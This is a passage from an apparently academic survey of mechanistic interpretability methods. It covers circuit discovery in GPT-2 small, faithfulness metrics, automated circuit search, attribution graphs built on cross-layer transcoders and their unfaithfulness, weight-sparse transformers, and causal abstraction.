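| S-Inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal to the Name Mover Heads to avoid "John" |
| Name Mover | the final "to" | mostly "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | the final "to" | mostly "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | the final "to" | varies by head | a name, mainly when the Name Mover Heads are missing |

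Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards with path patching. They began with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary". An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values. The values seemed only to copy names, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. So they patched the path from each earlier head to the queries at the final position, and for four heads this greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". Patching all four at once made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject.

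The next experiments varied the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence separately. They showed that the four S-Inhibition Heads transmit both, with position having the larger effect. These heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the first one's position from other heads. Patching the paths into their values identified two Duplicate Token Heads and two Induction Heads.

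Wang and colleagues also tested what passes along this connection by replacing the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal was different. This reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that the connection carries mainly the position signal, which a list of important heads could not show.

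Some links are less certain. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads to confirm that these heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. They did not work out how induction heads, which were known for continuing repeated sequences, come to supply a position here. They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

Wang and colleagues did, however, use the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small avoids whichever name it has already seen twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the failures. They concede that someone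 could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They defined F(C) as the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names when only the circuit C is running, and F(M) as the same average for the full model. Their first criterion was *faithfulness*, which requires

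|F(M) − F(C)|

to be small. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's fell short by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

This criterion cannot detect a missing part that duplicates one already in the circuit. Suppose a network has two identical routes, C₁ and C₂, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 3. A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same components are missing from both. For every set K of components in the circuit,

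|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". If K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still scores 3 by using C₂.

*Minimality* guards against unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large, which means that v makes a difference once K is gone. The set K is needed to reveal the effect of components that have a duplicate.

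The indirect-object circuit passed an undemanding test of minimality. Each head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, for a set K that Wang and colleagues chose separately for each head. The circuit did less well on completeness. It stayed close to the model when K was random or an entire class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to maximize the discrepancy, the discrepancy reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. Most of the sets built this way mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

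Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the full circuit. It did worse on completeness with random sets and with whole classes, though the step-by-step search found equally large discrepancies in both circuits. Faithfulness alone would have given them reason to prefer the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads they knew to be active.

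### How the score depends on the measurement

The 87% figure depends on several measurement choices, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied one by one in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes lets a head in the circuit send its output to any later head, whereas ablating edges lets it send output only along the edges that the circuit includes.

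Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores. With averages as replacement values, and with each head kept active only at the token positions where the circuit places it, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with values from individual sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions. The circuit also scored higher on sentences where the subject comes first than on those where the other name does, and its score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

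Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage:

100 × E[circuit's difference] / E[model's difference],

where E is the average over prompts. One can instead take the percentage for each prompt and then average:

100 × E[circuit's difference / model's difference].

Suppose there are only two prompts.

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model | Size of the error |
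|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 4 | 200% | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 125% | 2 |

The circuit is 100% faithful by the first method, since both averages are 3, and 125% faithful by the second. A reader cannot tell from either number that the circuit is wrong by 2, or two thirds of the model's average score, on every prompt. The simplest remedy is to also report the average size of the error, because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel in that average.

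The real circuit has the same problem. Miller and colleagues found that it matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores were tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. The second method of averaging is especially sensitive to such cases.

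One response is that different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so researchers knew exactly how it worked. At each point in a text, it computed the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One edge carried only information about the characters' positions, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore appears unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit.

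Both answers are right, because they depend on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, a researcher should use zeros for the indirect-object circuit only if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. This defence does not cover the number of sentences in the reference set or the order of averaging, which also change the score but do not correspond to different questions about the network.

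### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues needed many experiments and much judgement to find one circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the usual work into three steps: choosing a behaviour with prompts and a metric, choosing the size of the components, and patching repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC).

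ACDC takes four inputs: the model's graph, a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ.

1. Let H be the whole graph, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next node and one of the edges entering it. Remove the edge temporarily by sending along it the value it had on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further H's predictions are now from the full model's. If the increase is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
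4. Repeat until every edge has had its turn, then return what remains of H.

The distance in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and H give to token t. It is zero when the two sets of predictions agree. If τ is 0.01 and removing an edge raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, the edge goes. The comparison is always with the current H, so small losses can accumulate. A hundred such removals would add 0.4.

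The output is a graph without labels, and researchers still have to work out what each part does. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One of these lets GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were already known, and they covered all five types of component in the earlier account.

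Other results were less consistent. When ACDC used the logit difference as its metric on the indirect-object task, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, because these heads lower the logit difference and removing them does not reduce it. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. The choice of corrupted prompts also had a large effect. Conmy and colleagues add that the circuits they checked ACDC against may be wrong. The one for the indirect-object task has 1,041 edges, and a list compiled by hand probably includes some wrong edges and misses some correct ones.

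A greedy search like this also handles redundancy badly. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other. The resulting circuit can be faithful and still fail the completeness test. It also depends on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a method by Aaquib Syed and colleagues, estimates all the effects together. As Barez and colleagues explain, it scores the edge from component i to component j as

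s ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt).

Here M is the performance metric, h is the activation that passes along the edge, and the two values of h come from the ordinary and corrupted prompts. The derivative measures how fast M changes with a small change in h. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores in absolute value.

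The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the two values of h. Suppose the metric equals h up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and that h is 2 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the derivative at h = 2 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

EAP-IG, a variant that Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses integrated gradients. It averages the derivative over several points between the two runs. In the example, the derivative is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. The method needs a separate backward pass for each point.

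A third group of methods learns a mask over the graph by gradient descent, balancing faithfulness against the number of edges kept. Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually find smaller circuits, but that the results depend on random factors and on training settings such as the learning rate. Most discovery methods combine scores over many prompts to find one circuit for a task. Some recent studies instead look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt, which avoids averaging over different computations but supports a narrower claim.

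The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares the faithfulness of circuits found by different discovery methods on the same tasks. Attribution methods and learned masks did best. The ranking is useful for choosing a method, but it has the same dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues found, and a high rank does not show that a circuit is complete. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

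### Statistical tests of six circuits

A faithfulness score does not come with a standard for how high it should be. To supply one, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to fall behind it. The tests allowed any probability between 40% and 60%.
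- *Independence*: once the circuit is knocked out, the score of what remains should tell us nothing about the score of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

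| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a code comment) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (the year task) | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. The tests are strict, and a circuit that always recovers 87% of the model's score would fail the equivalence test because it always scores lower than the model. But that test ignores the size of the errors, so the circuit in the two-prompt example would pass because it outscores the model exactly half the time. A pass in the first two columns means only that the test did not detect a departure from the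 ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

The failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because they tested heads and Shi and colleagues tested edges. Every head can matter even if some of the connections between heads do not. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require a circuit to be minimal, so by their definition neither set of edges is a circuit as published.

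The circuits did much better when Shi and colleagues compared them with random subgraphs. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out the same number of edges elsewhere in the network. The circuits are therefore very unlikely to be arbitrary selections, but these results don't show how much of the behaviour each one explains.

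Oddly, for both tasks in GPT-2 small, knocking out the circuit hurt performance more than knocking out the entire model, but only when the replacement values came from a similar prompt with a few words changed. Knocking out the entire model with these values amounts to running the intact model on the other prompt, whereas knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from the two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged by knockout damage alone, because the damage partly reflects the choice of prompts.

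### Finding the smallest circuit

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour. Testing every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million experiments, and a graph with 32,000 edges has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subgraphs. A good algorithm may be able to skip most of these candidates, so their number alone does not make the problem hard. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined whether such algorithms can exist for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons.

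They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Many versions stay hard even if one limits certain properties of the network or the circuit, or accepts an approximate answer. Some more modest problems are tractable.

These proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a fast, general procedure that always finds the smallest faithful circuit, so a researcher who calls a circuit minimal needs an argument specific to that network. They do not rule out methods that usually work well on trained networks, which may have regularities that make their circuits easier to find. Researchers can also still find a small, faithful circuit and test it.

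Researchers usually argue that components form a circuit by showing that removing any single edge does harm, but this doesn't show that the circuit needs all its edges. Suppose one edge adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and another subtracts 3. A search that tests one edge at a time with KL divergence will keep both, because removing either changes the output a great deal. But removing both together changes nothing, so the smallest faithful circuit contains neither. A researcher who wants the shortest sufficient computation should leave them out, while one who wants to know what the network does on these prompts should keep them, because both are active whenever it produces the behaviour.

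## Claims read off a replacement model

The circuits that researchers found in GPT-2 small consist mainly of attention heads. Tracing a computation through the MLPs is harder, whether researchers use neurons or SAE latents. Neurons are often polysemantic. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The effect of one latent on another through an MLP therefore depends on what else is active at the time.

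Researchers can replace a network's MLPs with transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they read an MLP's input and predict its output. They can then follow effects from latent to latent in the resulting replacement model. Any circuit found this way is, strictly speaking, a circuit in the replacement model. Researchers who attribute it to the original network also claim that the replacement reaches the same outputs by the same steps. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

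### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic uses. Its basis is a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In simplified notation,

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ,

where x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the latents' activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the prediction error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty.

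To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors at their values from the original run and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict. If an MLP outputs 10 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node adds 3. The local model's output on the prompt then matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the two models work alike, because the researchers added the missing part themselves. If an intervention lowers the MLP's real output to 6 and the transcoder's prediction to 5, the error node still adds 3, so the local model gives 8 instead of 6.

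With these quantities fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from latent s to latent t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up all the linear routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If a "Texas" latent has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" latent is 0.4, the edge is 1.2. If a "capital" latent supplies another 0.9 and an error node −0.3, the "say Austin" latent receives 1.8 in total and fires if that exceeds its threshold.

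The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output along all paths and keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Ameisen and colleagues then group latents by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt that asks for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so they merge the three into one node. Clustering algorithms could not produce all the groupings the researchers needed. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say during" would therefore stand for a group of latents that researchers had assembled.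 Ameisen and colleagues do not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for.

### Steps that the graph cannot show

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. The same problem would arise with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the central step is a change in what the Name Mover Heads attend to.

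Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, since they affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, so they can miss the cause of a hallucination, which may be that something suppressed the latents for "can't answer".

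### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer.

In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, "capital" latents activate "say a capital" latents, and both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

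They then inhibited each group in Claude itself by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group reduced the "Texas" latents, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. When they took the "California" latents from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the "Texas" group, the model answered "Sacramento".

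Their conclusion is that the model performs two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. It combines several statements with different support:

| Statement | Main support |
|---|---|
| Latents associated with Texas are active on this prompt | The transcoder's reading of Claude's activations, and other texts on which the latents fire |
| In the replacement model, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin" | The graph |
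| These groups affect Claude's answer | The inhibition experiments |
| The group for the state determines which capital Claude names | The swap with California |
| A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates as well | The direct edges in the graph |

The reduction in the "Texas" latents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interventions also keep attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct effect from one latent to the next is then "nearly forced" to appear. Later effects are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore the best support for an intermediate step. But the researchers swapped whole groups of latents at strengths they chose, and they did so on only a few closely related prompts.

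In Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyme, the graph suggested that Claude planned the rhyme before starting the line, whereas they had expected it to choose the rhyme at the end. Claude continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the graph led back from that word to "rabbit" and "habit" latents on the line break before the new line. When the researchers suppressed these latents and added a "green" latent at one position at a time, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time. They found planned-word latents in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no latents for the planned words.

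### How closely the replacement follows the model

In Anthropic's own tests, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer research model, run without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text as a whole. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of most of the published cases. In one example graph from the small model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

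Matching outputs is weak evidence that two models compute them through the same steps, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. In a broader test, they applied the same perturbations to the small model and its local replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded over later layers, especially in the size of the changes, which they suspect is partly because they had fixed the LayerNorm divisors. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they matched the direction of the changes slightly less well and the size clearly less well.

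Short chains of influence are therefore more credible than long ones. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as existence proofs and call them a biased sample because they selected prompts where the method worked.

Other groups have since adopted the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open-source library for it in *Circuit-Tracer*, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Both efforts show that the method works outside Anthropic's software, but neither is a fully independent check, because Lindsey and Ameisen took part in both.

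### The right outputs by the wrong steps

A transcoder can match a network perfectly and still compute its outputs differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes absolute values using two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The point is easiest to see in a version with two numbers. Suppose the training data consist of the point (1, 1), repeated many times, and other points in which neither number is positive. Consider a substitute with three latents:

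- ReLU(−x₁), which writes to the first output
- ReLU(−x₂), which writes to the second output
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes equally to both outputs

On (1, 1), only the third latent is active, with a value of 1, so the output is (1, 1), which is correct. On all the other training points, the third latent is inactive and the first two give the right answer. The substitute is also sparser than the original, which needs two active units for (1, 1), so the sparsity penalty favours it.

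In effect, the substitute has memorised a point that the network processes like any other. The two therefore differ on a new input: on (1, 0), the network gives (1, 0), but the substitute gives (0, 0). They also differ when we intervene on the familiar point. If we lower the first number from 1 to 0.5, the network's output becomes (0.5, 1), while the substitute's becomes (0.5, 0.5), because a single latent controls both of the substitute's outputs.

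Olah's own experiment used more varied data, including single positive numbers, and repeated one point until it made up about 5% of the inputs. The transcoder still learned a latent for that point, and it distorted its other latents so that they no longer fired on it. Memorisation required both repeated data and a sparsity penalty.

Olah distinguishes representation from computation. A dictionary that reconstructs activations may describe them awkwardly, but it still describes what they contain. A transcoder is also supposed to describe how the network gets from input to output, and it can get this wrong even when its reconstruction is perfect. One reply is that a transcoder has to match the network after every step, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. Olah accepts that this limits the problem, but the transcoder still diverged from the toy network's algorithm, which has only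 one step.

Olah suggests penalising differences between the network's Jacobian and the substitute's. A Jacobian is the matrix that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input. At (1, 1) in the example, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the substitute's has ones everywhere. Adding this penalty removed the memorising latent in his experiment, though some other latents stayed slightly distorted. He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and he doubts that real transcoders should match the Jacobian exactly, since superposition probably blurs it.

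### When a transcoder skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a failure that bears more directly on attribution graphs. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true. According to their LessWrong post, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer, even though removing the second-layer neuron from the real network stops it from computing the answer.

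They blame the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's output vectors. A latent that writes with strength 1 to one layer has a length of 1. Writing with strength 1 to a second layer raises that length only to √2 (about 1.41), whereas adding a separate latent for the second layer would bring the total to 2. Training therefore favours early latents that write to many layers.

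Real language models show signs of the same bias. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders that were trained together, but each wrote to only one layer, had no such imbalance. In graphs from a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while in graphs from ordinary transcoders it was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the correct circuits in these models.

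Because of the bias, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be either a real shortcut in Claude or a two-step route that the transcoder has collapsed into one. The evidence for the "Texas" step is stronger, since it appeared despite a penalty that tends to remove such steps, and the swap with California also supports it.

A reader of the post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school always give the same answers but are still different procedures. A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour can accept the reader's standard. But a claim that Claude works out the state before the capital is about the procedure, so matching outputs, even on new inputs, cannot settle it. Settling it requires interventions on the intermediate steps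 of the original network.

### Training the network itself to be sparse

Researchers can avoid the problem of imitation by training a network that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, then pruned the model separately for each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code. The nodes of their circuits are rows and columns of the weight matrices, the finest division available.

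Many of the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, and they apply to a task as a whole, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. But making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability, and Gao and colleagues think the training is too expensive for the method ever to produce frontier models directly.

A later study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tested individual weights across the whole training distribution. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the account on new data. The accounts passed for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret, but the accounts still failed for most of the nonzero weights in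 the sparse models.

The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, an independent replication, reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents four lines of evidence that their pruning method finds unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. A search that rewards these will favor a small subgraph that solves the task differently from the full model over a larger one that solves it the same way. Sparse weights remove the need for a transcoder, but a pruned circuit still has to pass the same tests of faithfulness and completeness as any other circuit.

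A correct circuit in a sparse model proves that a transformer can perform the task in that way, but by itself it is little evidence of how an ordinary dense model does so. Dense models are trained without pressure to use few connections, so they may learn a different procedure, and researchers who want to extend the finding have to look for the same steps in the dense model. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on this, using "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one at every layer. The sparse model then serves as a replacement for the dense one, so any claim about the dense model again depends on whether the two compute their outputs by the same steps.

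## The claim that a network implements an algorithm

Someone who says that Claude works out the state before the capital is describing an algorithm, a series of steps that one could write down without mentioning latents or weights. This is a stronger claim than that the network gives the right outputs, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. It is also stronger than the claim that certain components form a circuit, because the researcher also has to say what the values passing along the circuit's edges stand for.

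### Two senses of "level"

Researchers often say that an algorithm describes a network at a higher level, but "level" has two meanings. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and which steps lead to the output, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register computes sums. It may add digit by digit from right to left, carrying as needed, and it may use gears or transistors to do so.

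Philosophers of mechanism such as Craver use "level" to describe the relation between a whole and its parts. A circuit is at a higher level than its attention heads because the heads are parts of it. Marr's three levels are descriptions of the same machine, and they aren't related as whole and part. For example, the procedure of carrying digits is not a part of addition.

Suppose a network adds 47 and 38, and a researcher says that "the network adds the carry". This is a claim at Marr's algorithmic level. It means that some intermediate quantity equals 1 when the units digits add up to ten or more, and that the tens digit of the answer depends on this quantity. The quantity could be anywhere in the network. "This head moves the carry to the tens position" is also a claim about a specific part of the network, so it needs more evidence. An ablation might show that the head affects the tens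 digit, but the head could be moving the digits 7 and 8 themselves, with a later MLP computing the carry from them.

Algorithms can also be more or less specific. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training neural networks. Adam is a version with a particular rule for updating the weights, and any program that runs Adam also needs a learning rate. Two programs can therefore share an algorithm under a general description but not under a more specific one.

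### Two algorithms for modular addition

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so that 9 + 5 = 2. They found that the network places each number a on several circles, at an angle wa, where w differs from circle to circle. It then combines the coordinates of the two numbers using identities such as

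cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

which give the position of the sum on each circle. Each candidate answer c gets a logit that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the circles, and this is largest when c is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues supported this account with the network's weights and with ablations. Removing the frequencies that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance, and removing the others did not.

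In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this the "clock" algorithm and showed that some networks learn a different one, which they called "pizza". These networks average the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The two algorithms give the same answers but can be told apart by the logits. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and for 3 and 9 it is the centre itself, which has no direction. In the pizza algorithm, the contribution of one circle to the logit of c is therefore proportional to

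|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while in the clock algorithm the first factor is missing. Zhong and colleagues could check whether the logits varied with a − b. A pizza network still gets the right answer for numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle because they are usually not opposite on the others.

Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks used several in parallel. Both kinds of network represent numbers on circles, so a researcher who found only the circles would have identified a feature correctly without knowing which algorithm used it.

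### Matching interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers can treat both as causal models, in which each variable is a function of earlier ones. An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to which variables of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm and τ for the alignment map. The condition is

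τ(N_I(x)) = A_τ(I)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention I on the aligned activations. In words, changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats mediation analysis, a common framework for patching experiments, as the special case where the algorithm has only an input, an intermediate variable and an output.

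*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might compute x + y first and then add z, or it might start with another pair. Researchers can't distinguish these algorithms by looking at the network's ordinary outputs, but they can with an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. They take the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum in a run on a source input and patch it into a run on a base input.

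Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). If the activation holds x + y, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds y + z, the output should be 14 + 1 = 15. If it holds x + z, the output should be 13 + 2, which is also 15, so this pair of inputs doesn't distinguish the last two algorithms. Changing the source to (4, 7, 9) does.

| What the swapped activation holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
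|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 15 | 17 |
| x + z | 15 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 20 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. As the table shows, the score can depend on which inputs the researcher pairs. Pairs on which two algorithms give the same output raise the IIA of both, even if the network implements only one.

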